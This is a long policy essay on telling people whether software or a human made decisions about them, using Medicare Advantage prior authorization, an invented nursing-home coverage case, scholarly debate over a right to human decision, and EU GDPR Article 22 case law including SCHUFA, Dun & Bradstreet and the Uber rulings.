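# Telling people whether a machine or a human made a decision about them

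## Who decides when software and people both handle a case

Insurers, lenders, employers and public bodies use software to help decide whether a person gets a treatment, a loan, a job or a benefit. Sometimes the software decides alone. Often staff take some part, which can mean anything from reading the whole file to clicking a button. The person affected usually cannot tell which happened, and lawmakers in Europe and some US states have begun to require organisations to say. Anyone who writes or must comply with such a requirement needs a clear account of who did what, which everyday phrases like "automated" and "human in the loop" do not provide.

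American health insurance has produced much of the controversy, and Medicare Advantage comes up constantly. Under Medicare Advantage, private insurers contract with the federal government to provide the benefits of Medicare, the public health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. About 35 million people belong to these plans in 2026, according to the American Hospital Association's *MA insurers made 53 million prior authorization determinations in 2024*. That is more than half of everyone on Medicare, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), by the health policy research group KFF. The government pays each plan a fixed monthly rate per member, however much care the member uses, according to the Medicare Rights Center, an advocacy group. A plan therefore keeps more money when it pays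 for less care.

Prior authorization is an insurer's approval of care before it will pay, used to control costs and reduce low-value care. A decision to deny, reduce or end cover is called an adverse determination. KFF found that 95% of Medicare Advantage members are in plans that require prior authorization for a stay in a skilled nursing facility, which provides short-term nursing and therapy after an illness, injury or operation. In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers decided nearly 53 million prior authorization requests and denied 4.1 million of them, about 7.7%, in full or in part. *KFF: Insurers Denied 12%-18% of Prior Authorization Requests in 2025* (MedCity News, 2026) reported a 12% denial rate for 2025, but that figure covers only standard requests at 14 insurers, so comparing it with the 2024 rate doesn't show a trend.

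### From software alone to a person alone

Who decides depends largely on what happens when the person does nothing. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call a required human approval a gate, because no decision comes out without it. They call a power to veto a switch, because the decision goes ahead unless somebody steps in. Their example comes from an older scale of automation, on which two neighbouring levels look almost the same. At one level the computer acts once a human approves, and at the next it acts unless a human objects within a limited time. If an overworked reviewer never gets to the file, the process stops at the first level and goes ahead at the second.

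*Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor* (2025) divides the possible arrangements of people and software into twenty types. Six arrangements between full automation and an unaided human are enough to describe a decision to the person it affects.

Software sometimes decides alone. One US health insurer described a vendor's model that finds patterns in past prior authorization requests reviewed by clinicians, estimates the probability that a new request is medically necessary, and approves it if that probability reaches a set threshold. The description appears in *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, a survey of 93 insurers by state regulators, published by their national association, the NAIC. Of the 84 insurers that placed their algorithms on a scale from automation to support, 54 said none ran without human intervention. The answers were self-reported, and the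 survey covered individual, employer and student policies, not Medicare Advantage.

Software can also make a decision that a person then signs. The decision doesn't take effect without the signature, but the software determines its content. If the signer does not examine the case and would rarely change the result, this is rubber-stamp review. The decision may then still count as solely automated, meaning it was reached without meaningful human involvement. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers solely automated decisions.

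A signature means more when software recommends and a person examines the file. Software in this role is called decision support, and a person is supposed to weigh its output before deciding. Baum and Laux give the example of a judge who considers a score for an offender's risk of reoffending alongside the law, the facts of the case and a personal impression. They ask whether the person could have formed the same judgment without the system. The answer is a matter of degree, because long exposure to a model can change what an analyst notices. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) makes the related point that a person may remain responsible for the final decision while the system shifts their attention and confidence enough to shape the judgment.

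Many American health insurers let software approve requests but allow only a person to deny them. Of 76 insurers that sell individual major medical policies, 52 reported to NAIC that they used, planned to use or were exploring AI to review prior authorization requests for approval, and 29 of those had it in production. Nine reported the same for denials, with four in production. Some insurers forbid their vendors to automate denials. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, has a similar rule for WISeR, a pilot that began in January 2026. In the pilot, technology companies review requests for a few services in traditional, government-run Medicare in six states. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency wants automatic approvals wherever possible, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal.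 The companies earn a percentage of what their reviews save, subject to audits and to penalties for inappropriate refusals, so the clinician's judgment matters a great deal. Requiring a person to take part in a denial doesn't determine how closely that person looks, and a reviewer who receives only the requests that the software failed to approve already has a hint about the expected answer.

Some organisations reverse the roles, so that a person decides and software checks. One insurer in the NAIC survey said its safeguards include tools that monitor the timing of decisions to detect automation bias in its staff. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

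In the last arrangement, a person reviews the decision only on appeal. Until somebody appeals, the decision is as automated as one that software makes alone. "Human review" can therefore mean review before or after a decision takes effect, and people learn little from a description that omits the timing. In Medicare Advantage, patients and their providers appealed 11.5% of denied requests in 2024, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*. At that rate, a plan that used human reviewers only for appeals could truthfully advertise human review even though nobody would look at almost nine in ten of its denials.

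### An invented case: cover that ends on day 17

The following case is invented and uses no details from actual patients, though plaintiffs have sued insurers over a real prediction tool, nH Predict.

An 84-year-old member of a Medicare Advantage plan breaks a hip, has surgery and moves to a skilled nursing facility with the plan's authorization. At admission, a software tool compares the patient with past patients and predicts a 17-day stay. In the second week, a chest infection interrupts therapy. On day 13, a care coordinator who works for a contractor of the plan notices that the predicted date is near and recommends to a physician that coverage end. The physician signs on day 14. On day 15, when the patient still cannot get from bed to chair without help, the facility hands over a letter saying that coverage ends on day 17.

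| Participant | Information available | Power to change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction tool | Age, diagnosis, living situation and mobility at admission; how long past patients stayed | None after admission, unless someone enters new data and runs it again |
| Care coordinator | The prediction; the facility's therapy notes, including the infection | Could hold the case back or recommend more days; could not end cover alone |
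| Physician | The prediction, the recommendation and a one-page summary; the full record on request | Could refuse to sign, set a later date or telephone the facility |
| Facility staff | The patient's condition day by day; the end date, but not how the plan arrived at it | Could send records and support an appeal; could not extend cover |
| Patient | Own condition; the letter | Could appeal |

The contractor in this example is realistic. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (HHS OIG, 2026), a report by the US health department's inspector general on 19 Medicare Advantage organisations, found that one contractor, naviHealth, had processed half of their requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. The figure covers admissions rather than decisions to end a stay, but it shows that "the plan decided" can be imprecise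 even when no software is involved.

The tool's figure of seventeen days is an estimate of how long similar patients tend to stay. Under Medicare's manual, which the Center for Medicare Advocacy (2018) quotes in a checklist for patients, cover depends instead on the patient's need for skilled care. A patient need not be improving to qualify, because skilled care may be necessary just to keep a condition from getting worse. Even an excellent estimate may therefore be no evidence that this patient, after this infection, has stopped needing a nurse or a therapist.

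The case is written to leave out whether the physician asked for the full record, and the patient would receive the same letter either way. If the physician requested the record and weighed it, the tool was decision support and a human reviewed the case before the decision took effect. If the physician only read the summary and signed, the software made the decision.

### How "made by a machine" and "reviewed by a human" can both be true

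The plan could say that a physician reviewed this case, and the patient's family could say that a computer decided it, and neither would be lying. The plan is reporting an event, the physician's sign-off. Cover could not end without it, because no letter would have gone out unsigned, and for Baum and Laux a mandatory sign-off puts the human in the chain of causes "however routine" it is. The family is talking about where the result came from. The tool fixed the date on which cover ended. If it had predicted 24 days and everyone else had behaved the same way, the letter would have arrived a week later.

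Who decides also depends on what counts as "the decision". Baum and Laux describe a car that asks its driver to confirm each lane change, chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. There is no single answer to whether a human is in control of that car. Similarly, the physician in the invented case had to approve ending cover but may have had no part in choosing day 17.

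It is therefore not enough to report that a person was involved. Baum and Laux argue that someone who must click "approve" on every case but exercises no judgment provides no oversight, and that a well-prepared supervisor who can step in but seldom does may protect people better. *Humanwashing* (2026) proposes asking what effect the human has on the decision, and suspecting that the human is there for show if there is no evident effect. But this test would also cast suspicion on a reviewer who reads every file carefully and agrees with the software every time, even though that reviewer would have stopped a bad output. A careful reviewer differs from one who approves everything without thinking in what each would do in cases that may not have arisen yet, so a signature on one file cannot show which kind of reviewer signed it.

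### Four things a person might be told

An organisation can tell the patient that software played a part, who decided, why, and how to challenge the result. It can provide any one of these without the others, although people often treat them all as a single thing, transparency.

Administrative law, which governs decisions by public officials, has long separated notice of a decision, the reasons for it and the routes of review. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) describes the Australian version. An agency notifies the person of the decision and explains how to start a review. On request, a person entitled to appeal can get a statement of reasons, which should contain the findings on the important facts, the evidence behind them and the reasons for the decision. The routes of review differ in what the reviewer may examine and change. Legislators designed this system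 for human officials, and Lyons and colleagues expect automated decisions to need additional elements.

Two cases show how people can receive one kind of information without another. Houston's school district used a statistical system to rate teachers and in some cases to end their contracts. Twelve teachers and their union went to court, arguing that they could not meaningfully challenge the results because the system's private designer kept its source code and method as trade secrets. The teachers knew that software had played a part but not why it had rated them as it did. In the second case, the researcher Sarah Myers West surveyed 519 social media users, some of whom had been told that they could appeal the removal of a post but not how. Of those surveyed, 245 had chosen not to appeal, and some of them said they did not know how or did not expect a reply.

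The patient in the invented case would receive a standard federal form, CMS's *Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage*. The form explains in detail how to challenge the decision. It gives the telephone number of an independent reviewer and says that services continue during the appeal, though a patient who loses may have to pay for any care after the end date. The deadline to appeal is noon on the day before cover ends. The federal rule behind the form, which FindLaw reproduces, requires the facility to deliver it at least two days before services end. A patient who gets the letter on day 15, two days before cover ends, therefore has until noon on day 16.

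The form identifies who decided only as "Your provider and/or health plan", which does not separate the nursing facility from the insurer. The reasons are on a second form, CMS's *Detailed Explanation of Non-coverage*, which has space for the facts, the Medicare coverage rules and any plan policy behind the decision. CMS's *FFS & MA NOMNC/DENC* page says patients get this form only if they ask for the fast appeal, so they must challenge the decision before they learn the grounds for it. Neither form has a line for the use of software or for the name of the physician who signed. A plan could put both in the first form's optional space for additional information, but nothing there prompts it to.

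Under the rule, delivery of a notice that lacks a required element is not valid, and the plan remains liable for the cost of care until two days after the patient receives a valid notice. The required elements include any other information that the Secretary of Health and Human Services requires, so the Secretary appears able to require a line about software without a new statute.

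## Reasons to tell people who decided, and reasons not to

The letter in the invented case gives the patient an end date and a number to call, but leaves out the prediction of 17 days. Whether the plan should disclose that prediction is a separate question from whether a person should have made the decision. Most of the academic debate concerns a right to a human decision. The law professor Aziz Huq, its best-known critic, rejects every general justification for such a right in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). Without that right, some reasons for telling people who decided no longer hold, but others do, because an organisation can admit that software made a decision without promising anyone a different decision-maker.

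### Respect for the person judged

According to the argument from respect, a decision about someone should rest on that person's own circumstances. Software that sorts people by their resemblance to others may miss those circumstances, so people should know when an organisation has used it. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) argues that people have a right to be an exception to such rules. It gives the example of loans, where the same applicant can pass under one scoring rule and fail under another because only one of them counts zip code. In the invented case, the chest infection makes the patient an exception.

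Huq replies that this doesn't separate software from people, since a program can receive individual evidence and an official can rely on generalisations. He ​borrows an example from philosophy to show what individual evidence adds. A laptop shows a blue screen 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue, and so does a friend who walks past and sees it. Both may be right, but only the friend would have believed something else if the screen had been another colour. The 17-day estimate is like the owner's belief because it would have been the same with or without the infection. A physician who relied only on the estimate would have the same limitation as the tool.

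Huq argues that whether a human or a machine decided matters when the state assigns blame or wants to deter people, but matters little for predictions. Medicare's test, however, is whether the patient needs skilled care now, which is a present fact and not a prediction. The patient therefore has good reason to care what evidence the plan used. Respect for the patient supports a label such as "decided by software" only if the label reliably indicates what that evidence was, and often it won't. A statement of what the decision-maker looked at would serve the patient better.

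Huq also doubts that people feel more respected when a human decides. Someone applying for welfare may find it more humiliating to be ranked by a hurried official, who might dislike them, than by an impersonal program. The evidence on this is mixed. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, showed people fictional automated decisions about loans, promotions and insurance prices. Participants raised concerns about arbitrariness, generalisation and indignity, but the thought that a decision was automated sometimes eased their sense of injustice. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, so the flaws of human judgment are not enough to justify replacing it.

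A more modest version of the argument is that plans should be candid about who decided. A plan that says a physician reviewed the case invites the patient to believe that the physician examined it. If the physician didn't, the plan has misled the patient, even if day 17 was the right date. Even if humans are no wiser or kinder than software, this version holds as long as patients draw that inference, which researchers could check by asking them.

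### Being able to challenge the decision

In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the law professor Danielle Keats Citron argued that people need to know how decisions about their American public benefits are made so that they can contest them. The constitutional guarantee of due process requires the government to give people notice and a chance to be heard when it takes away something important. According to Citron, adequate notice covers the issues, the evidence and how the agency decides. She described benefit systems that cut people off without warning, and others that kept no record of the facts and rules behind each step. Poor notice discourages some people from asking for a hearing and leaves the rest with little to argue.

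A claimant who knows that software was involved can ask whether the data were right and whether the programmers translated the law correctly. Citron also expected hearing officers to presume that computers are right, which is a form of automation bias. A claimant can hardly counter that bias without knowing that a computer was involved.

Courts might still refuse to pay for an expert to examine the program. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, they weigh the person's interest and the likely benefit of an extra procedure against its cost. Citron argues that courts will misjudge this balance if they consider only one case at a time. The Court declined to require full hearings for pupils facing short suspensions, reasoning that schools would have to pay for a new hearing for each pupil. But once an expert has found a software fault, correcting it in other cases costs almost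 nothing. Suppose an examination costs $50,000. That is too much to spend on a single $2,000 dispute, but if the same fault would wrongly take $2,000 from 500 people, finding it saves them $1 million. This argument holds only if many cases share the error and the agency repairs the program instead of settling with one claimant.

Due process restrains governments, but private companies do much of the scoring. In *The Scored Society*, Citron and Pasquale (2014) call for procedural safeguards where scores affect loans, work, housing and insurance. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) propose an individual right to challenge AI decisions, modelled on due process, to supplement regulation of whole systems. They classify possible designs by whether the law sets precise rules or broad standards, and by whether it grants only procedural rights or substantive ones too. The second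 distinction affects how much people need to know. If the law gives a patient only a deadline and a reviewer, the patient can appeal a health plan's decision without knowing that the plan used an AI tool. If the law also grants a right to a decision based on individual circumstances, the patient may need to know about the tool to discover that the plan violated that right.

One objection to telling people who decided is that reasons and an appeal route matter more. The patient in the invented case would win by showing from the therapy notes that skilled care is still necessary. The use of a prediction is not a ground for cover, and with a deadline of noon the next day, a telephone number would help the patient more than a paragraph about software. The objection seems right about what a letter should put first.

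This argument for not mentioning the software depends on an empirical premise, that the stated reasons are the ones that produced the result. A plan in Nevada shows how that premise could fail. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) reports that software would draft rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and evidence, and a human referee would review each draft and sign it if satisfied. The aim was to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. A claimant would receive reasons, possibly good ones, but couldn't tell whether the referee had worked through them. Similarly, the patient's detailed explanation might cite progress in therapy when the end date came from the tool.

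Huq's deeper doubt about individual challenges arises from the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake emerged only when one conscientious person looked into it. Huq accepts that the story is troubling but denies that it justifies a general right to human review. Wealth, social class and access to information may be better predictors of who appeals than the merits of the case, and a reviewer can't easily separate honest claims from dishonest ones. Reversing a correct refusal can also harm someone else, such as a needier applicant. Huq would rather spend the money on testing and repairing the tool.

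That may be the best way to reduce errors over several years, but it doesn't help a patient whose cover ends in two days. Kaminski and Urban avoid choosing between individual challenges and regulation of the system by proposing both. Huq's alternative is a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which at a minimum means one from a tool that doesn't rely on flawed training data and meets common industry standards. This also gives people a reason to want to know whether a machine decided, because they can't enforce the right without knowing.

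### What the public can learn from many notices

Telling individuals might also inform the public. Citron points out that programmers change rules when they turn them into code, and so make policy that nobody has debated. They do this more often by mistake or inattention than by design, according to *The Automated Administrative State* (2020). A lawyer or journalist can see a pattern to investigate if several hundred people have strange decisions and letters that mention the same tool, but not from one person's case.

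Outsiders are especially useful for finding errors the organisation has little reason to look for. Citron's example is the US government's "No Fly" list. Officials might well study and fix the matching program if a terrorist boarded a plane, but probably wouldn't if the program flagged a four-year-old. Similarly, a health plan can see in its accounts that it has paid for too many days of care, but a stay it ended too early looks like a saving if nobody appealed.

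This argument holds only if the notices identify the tool, someone collects them, and the faults show up across cases. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* supports the last condition, saying that a challenge to one decision can uncover errors throughout a system. Lyons and colleagues are more cautious, warning that individual reviews may not expose problems such as discrimination and that a third-party audit may work better. Regulators can also question companies directly, as the NAIC did, and could check the answers against letters to patients.

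Accountability is a good reason to tell somebody that software was used, but a public register might do this as well as a line in every letter. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* recommends recognising group rights to contest AI systems, which would mean sick people did not have to detect a pattern themselves. Huq also doubts that scattered individuals can use personal rights to correct an imbalance of power between themselves and a large organisation.

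### When people are paying for human judgment

People may also want to know who decides because they are paying for a person's judgment. Levesque (2024) uses "analog privilege" to describe a division in which elites get human attention and everyone else gets automated approximations. Examples include legal services, where the well-off can buy human representation, and social media, where a select few get human review of their posts. If human attention is becoming a premium good, customers who pay for it have the same interest as any other consumer in knowing whether they received what they bought.

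Huq suspects that the demand for human review may be little more than an "aesthetic preference", and The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) predicts that the public may eventually call for decisions by AI instead. Both could be right without defeating the argument from informed choice. A customer who ordered handmade furniture can complain about receiving the factory version without proving that handmade is sturdier. But the argument does require that people care about the difference, have an alternative, and find out who decides in time to choose it. The first two are empirical questions. Huq notes a 2018 survey in which patients preferred to see a doctor in person, but that doesn't establish that people feel the same about whoever approves the bill. The third depends on how disclosure is designed. A letter on day 15 comes too late for a patient to choose another insurer,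 so informed choice favours disclosure in the documents that people see before they enrol.

### Whether human review is a sign of quality

A physician's review is a sign of quality only if physicians do the task better than the software, or if they catch more of its errors than they add. Many people would take "a physician reviewed this" as such a sign, but recent evidence from diagnosis makes it hard to assume that physicians do the task better.

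Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) compares the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, against 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

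The physicians were generalists, who in practice could refer a very hard case to a specialist. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) noted that the study did not establish what would happen to real patients, and a hospital study was still to come. Working conditions probably matter too. In an earlier test of MAI-DxO, described in The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, 21 doctors had to work without textbooks, search engines or colleagues and got only 19.9% of the cases right. The two groups of physicians may have differed in other ways, but the low score is a reason to ask what resources a reviewing physician had. Still, a gap of 47 percentage points on the hard cases is large enough to refute any general assumption that a medical judgment is more reliable because a human made it.

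Huq's evidence bears on the second condition. In several studies of tools that predict reoffending, predictions became less accurate when professionals overrode them. Huq also cites the federal sentencing guidelines, a simple algorithm on paper, which the Supreme Court made advisory in 2005. Differences between judges then grew sharply, and in some places almost doubled. This doesn't prove that judges made more errors, since the guidelines may have been wrong. None of this research concerned insurance, but it does show that letting a person change the result can make matters worse. Citron worries that reviewers will defer to the computer too much, and Huq worries that they will override it badly, so for either reason the presence of a reviewer is weak evidence of a good decision.

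The Microsoft result can prove only so much about decisions on insurance cover, because they differ from diagnosis. The researchers could score each diagnosis against a known answer. No such answer exists for whether a patient still needs skilled care, because that decision applies a legal standard to a condition on which careful clinicians may disagree. A model trained on past decisions learns to reproduce them, including the mistakes. A model trained on past lengths of stay, like the tool in the invented case, may partly be learning when earlier insurers stopped paying. Huq himself considers machines unsuited to decisions that involve moral or other normative judgments, or that lack a sound measure of the outcome to predict.

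Huq wrote that in 2020 about predictive tools, and newer systems are probably less limited. A system that can work through a hard diagnosis could probably read the facility's notes and apply Medicare's rule, perhaps better than a physician working from a one-page summary. Independent clinicians could test this by judging a sample of cases from the full records, without knowing whether software or a physician had decided each one.

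The cases also differ in the interests of whoever runs the system. Microsoft's researchers wanted the right diagnosis. A Medicare Advantage plan gains from a shorter stay, and the plan or its contractor chooses the software, its settings and the physician who signs. An accurate model can still produce early end dates if someone sets it to, and a skilled physician can do the same under pressure. The patient would learn more from knowing what standard the plan applied, and how often independent reviewers reverse its decisions, than from knowing whether software or a physician made the decision.

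### What could go wrong with a duty to tell

If every organisation has to mention software, people may stop reading the notices. Huq's discussion of online privacy gives some grounds for this concern, because people who have rights over their data often trade them away for small immediate rewards. But the number of notices would depend on how lawmakers write the duty. Medicare Advantage insurers approve most prior authorization requests, so a duty limited to denials would leave out most of those decisions. The disclosure could also be a sentence in a letter that the patient already has reason to read, though whether patients would notice it would need to be tested.

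The label could also mislead those who do read it. Huq reports that in 2018 Flint, Michigan, under pressure from residents, gave up a highly effective program for locating defective water pipes and returned to human choices, which found far fewer of them. Binns and colleagues cite research in which people distrusted systems despite assurances of accuracy, and other research in which they relied on systems too much. A patient might therefore waste effort contesting a sound automated decision, or accept a poor one because a doctor signed it. Experiments can measure these effects, but even large ones wouldn't clearly justify withholding the label. An organisation that hides its use of software to prevent distrust also keeps people from distrusting bad software. It could instead publish error rates for the software and for its human reviewers, which would give people a better basis for trust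 than the label.

An organisation can escape a duty that covers only solely automated decisions by adding a person. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* makes a related criticism of Article 22 of the GDPR, which in effect requires a human without explaining how to judge the quality of the review. The cheapest reviewer is one who signs quickly and rarely disagrees. Under the Nevada plan, a referee who agreed with a draft would only have to sign it, while one who disagreed would have to revise it and the agency would investigate the discrepancy. In the invented case, the physician's signature might free the plan from having to tell the patient anything, even if the physician had read only the summary.

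Whether organisations would respond this way is an empirical question, but lawmakers can remove the incentive now. They can apply the duty whenever software materially influenced an adverse decision, and require the notice to state what the human reviewer examined. A plan would then gain nothing from having a person rubber-stamp the software's output, because the notice would have to disclose how little that person reviewed. This rule would require more notices, and its scope would be harder to define. Almost every insurance file passes through some software, so lawmakers would have to distinguish a tool that proposes an end date from one that only prints the letter.

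## What European data protection law requires

The GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, requires organisations to tell people about solely automated decisions, but it contains much less about software that only advises a person. Courts and regulators have made it harder for organisations to avoid this duty by having someone sign off on decisions without reviewing them. The EU's AI Act will add duties that apply however carefully a person reviewed the decision.

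### The test in Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to certain solely automated decisions. Lawyers long disagreed about whether people had to invoke this right or it worked as a ban. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, December 2023), the Court of Justice of the EU held that it is a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break the rule even if nobody objects. Applying the rule requires determining whether there was a decision, how seriously it affected the person, whether software alone produced it, whether an exception applies and which safeguards are required.

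The main issue in *SCHUFA* was what counts as a decision. SCHUFA is a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked the company what data it held and how it had arrived at the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it had made no decision, because it only sent scores to its customers, who chose whom to lend to.

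The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases. On SCHUFA's view of the law, nobody would have had to explain the refusal, because the scoring company would have made no decision and the bank would not have known how the company calculated the score. The Court set no threshold for "strongly". Refusals in almost all cases are evidently enough, but it is unclear whether the score would still count as a decision if banks departed from it a third of the time.

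The decision must also have a legal effect on the person or affect them in a similarly significant way. The main guidance on this comes from the Article 29 Working Party, the group of European data protection authorities that preceded the European Data Protection Board. Its guidelines on automated decisions and profiling (WP251, revised in February 2018) give cancelling a contract and denying a statutory benefit as examples of legal effects. Similarly significant decisions include those that affect someone's access to credit, work, education or health services.

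Whether a decision was "based solely on automated processing" depends on what the people involved did. According to the WP251 guidelines, which do not bind courts, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies the software's output without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. A reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. It is easier to check whether a reviewer had authority, competence and access to the file than whether they paid attention.

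A solely automated decision with serious effects is lawful only when it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it, or when the person has given explicit consent. WP251 interprets "necessary" narrowly, so an organisation cannot rely on the contract if an effective and less intrusive method exists. But it accepts that an employer with tens of thousands of applications might need software for a first sift. Article 22(4) sets a stricter rule for decisions based on health data and other sensitive categories. These require suitable safeguards and either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A health insurer therefore can't justify such a decision on the basis of the insurance contract alone.

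An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a specific law, that law must contain the safeguards. Human intervention under Article 22 is therefore a review that the person can request after the decision. Under WP251, the reviewer should reassess all the relevant data, including anything the person has added.

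### What organisations must tell people, and when

Three provisions of the GDPR impose almost the same disclosure duty, but they differ in what triggers it. The organisation must tell the person that it uses automated decision-making, give "meaningful information about the logic involved", and explain the significance and expected consequences of the processing for that person.

| Provision | Trigger | Time limit |
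|---|---|---|
| Article 13(2)(f) | The organisation collects data from the person | At the time of collection |
| Article 14(2)(g) | The organisation gets the data from someone else | Within a reasonable period and at most a month; sooner if it contacts the person or passes the data on |
| Article 15(1)(h) | The person asks | Without undue delay and normally within a month, with a possible extension of two months |

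None of these requires the information to accompany the decision. A lender can comply with Article 13 through a privacy notice that the customer scrolled past when opening an account, then send a refusal years later that doesn't mention software. WP251 recommends giving people a link to an appeals process when they receive the decision, with a timescale for the review and a named contact, but only as good practice. Some national laws, including France's, require more at that point.

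The GDPR's preamble mentions a right to an explanation of the particular decision, but the preamble isn't binding and the articles don't repeat the phrase. Scholars debated for years whether a general description of the system would be enough. The Court of Justice answered much of this question in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22).

That case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found CK insufficiently creditworthy. An Austrian court held that the agency had failed to give CK meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. When CK tried to enforce that ruling, the Vienna city administration refused, saying the agency had already disclosed enough, although the agency had disclosed nothing more since the ruling.

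The Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually used to reach the result from CK's data. The explanation must be concise, intelligible and easy to access. An algorithm, or a detailed description of every step, would not meet this requirement, because few people could use either to work out what had happened to them. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. For a credit score, this could mean telling an applicant that two fewer missed payments would have led to approval.

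The Court also ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet* on trade secrets, the ground on which SCHUFA had refused OQ. An organisation that believes an explanation would expose a trade secret can no longer decide the matter alone. It must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. National law may not exclude access as a general rule whenever trade secrets are at stake.

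Under the judgment, the explanation must be good enough for people to express their point of view and contest the decision under Article 22. But people still have to ask for the explanation and may wait a month for it, and the judgment concerns only the automated decisions that Article 22 covers.

### How a nominal human can remove the duties

All three disclosure provisions refer to automated decision-making as Article 22 defines it, so they do not require disclosure if a person took a meaningful part in the decision. The organisation itself judges whether the person's part was meaningful, usually before anyone outside has seen the process, and it has an obvious incentive to overstate its reviewers' role. Someone who receives no notice has little reason to suspect that software made the decision, and so little reason to challenge the organisation's judgment.

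The GDPR's wording leaves some room for a wider duty, because it requires organisations to provide information about the logic of automated decisions "at least in" the cases Article 22 covers. However, WP251 treats disclosure beyond those cases as good practice, so an organisation could decline to provide it. The GDPR's general requirement of fair and transparent processing still applies, but it doesn't explicitly require organisations to tell people what part software played in a decision.

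Uber deactivated the accounts of several drivers after its systems signalled possible fraud. When the drivers asked for information about the automated decisions, Uber replied that its staff had reviewed the cases. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that the human review was much more than a purely symbolic act. For example, Uber had not explained how qualified the staff were. The court ordered Uber to give the drivers information about the logic behind the deactivations, and held that trade secrecy did not justify refusing the request.

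In a parallel ruling against Ola, another ride-hailing company, the court extended the right to information to fraud probability scores and drivers' earnings profiles. Both could affect the work a driver received, though neither was a dismissal. The court treated an intermediate output of the software as a decision when it had serious consequences of its own, eight months before *SCHUFA* took a similar approach.

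The Uber ruling matters most because it required Uber to do more than say that a team existed and looked at cases, and the drivers did not have to prove what the team did. This fits the GDPR's principle of accountability, under which an organisation must be able to demonstrate that it complies. A company with no records to demonstrate this is in a weak position. But the drivers needed more than two years of litigation, even with a union's support, and a Dutch appeal court's judgment does not bind courts elsewhere in the EU.

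*SCHUFA* applies most clearly when one organisation produces a score and another uses it. A bank that employs a diligent loan officer may fall outside Article 22 while the scoring company remains inside it. The reasoning is less certain to apply within a single organisation. If a score counts as a decision when a bank draws strongly on it, an in-house score might also count as one when an in-house reviewer does. But the Court relied partly on the fact that, with two companies involved, neither would have had to explain the score, and that gap doesn't exist within one company.

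The GDPR gives people reasonable protection when the human reviewer does nothing, provided that someone brings a case. It protects them much less when the reviewer does some work but relies heavily on the software. In that case, the organisation can lawfully leave the software out of every notice it sends.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package intended to simplify EU digital law. The proposal would have allowed decisions with serious effects to be based solely on automated processing, but only in the three situations that the GDPR already allows. The contract exception would have applied even if a human could also make the decision. The right to human intervention and the stricter rule for health data would have stayed.

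The case for the rewrite is mostly about the word "necessary". A person could make almost any decision that software makes, given enough time. If that alone rules out the contract exception, the exception hardly ever applies, and a lender that wants to approve small loans in seconds needs consent or a special law. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Barczentewicz, 2026) considers the change the Commission's most useful clarification of Article 22. Barczentewicz is affiliated with the International Center for Law & Economics, which had urged the EU to restrain data protection authorities from reading the GDPR in ways the Center regards as too broad.

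EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would replace a prohibition that has limited exceptions with conditional permission. It also expected the looser necessity test to make automation the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention becoming a formality. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), from the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, raised the same concern about abandoning a general ban.

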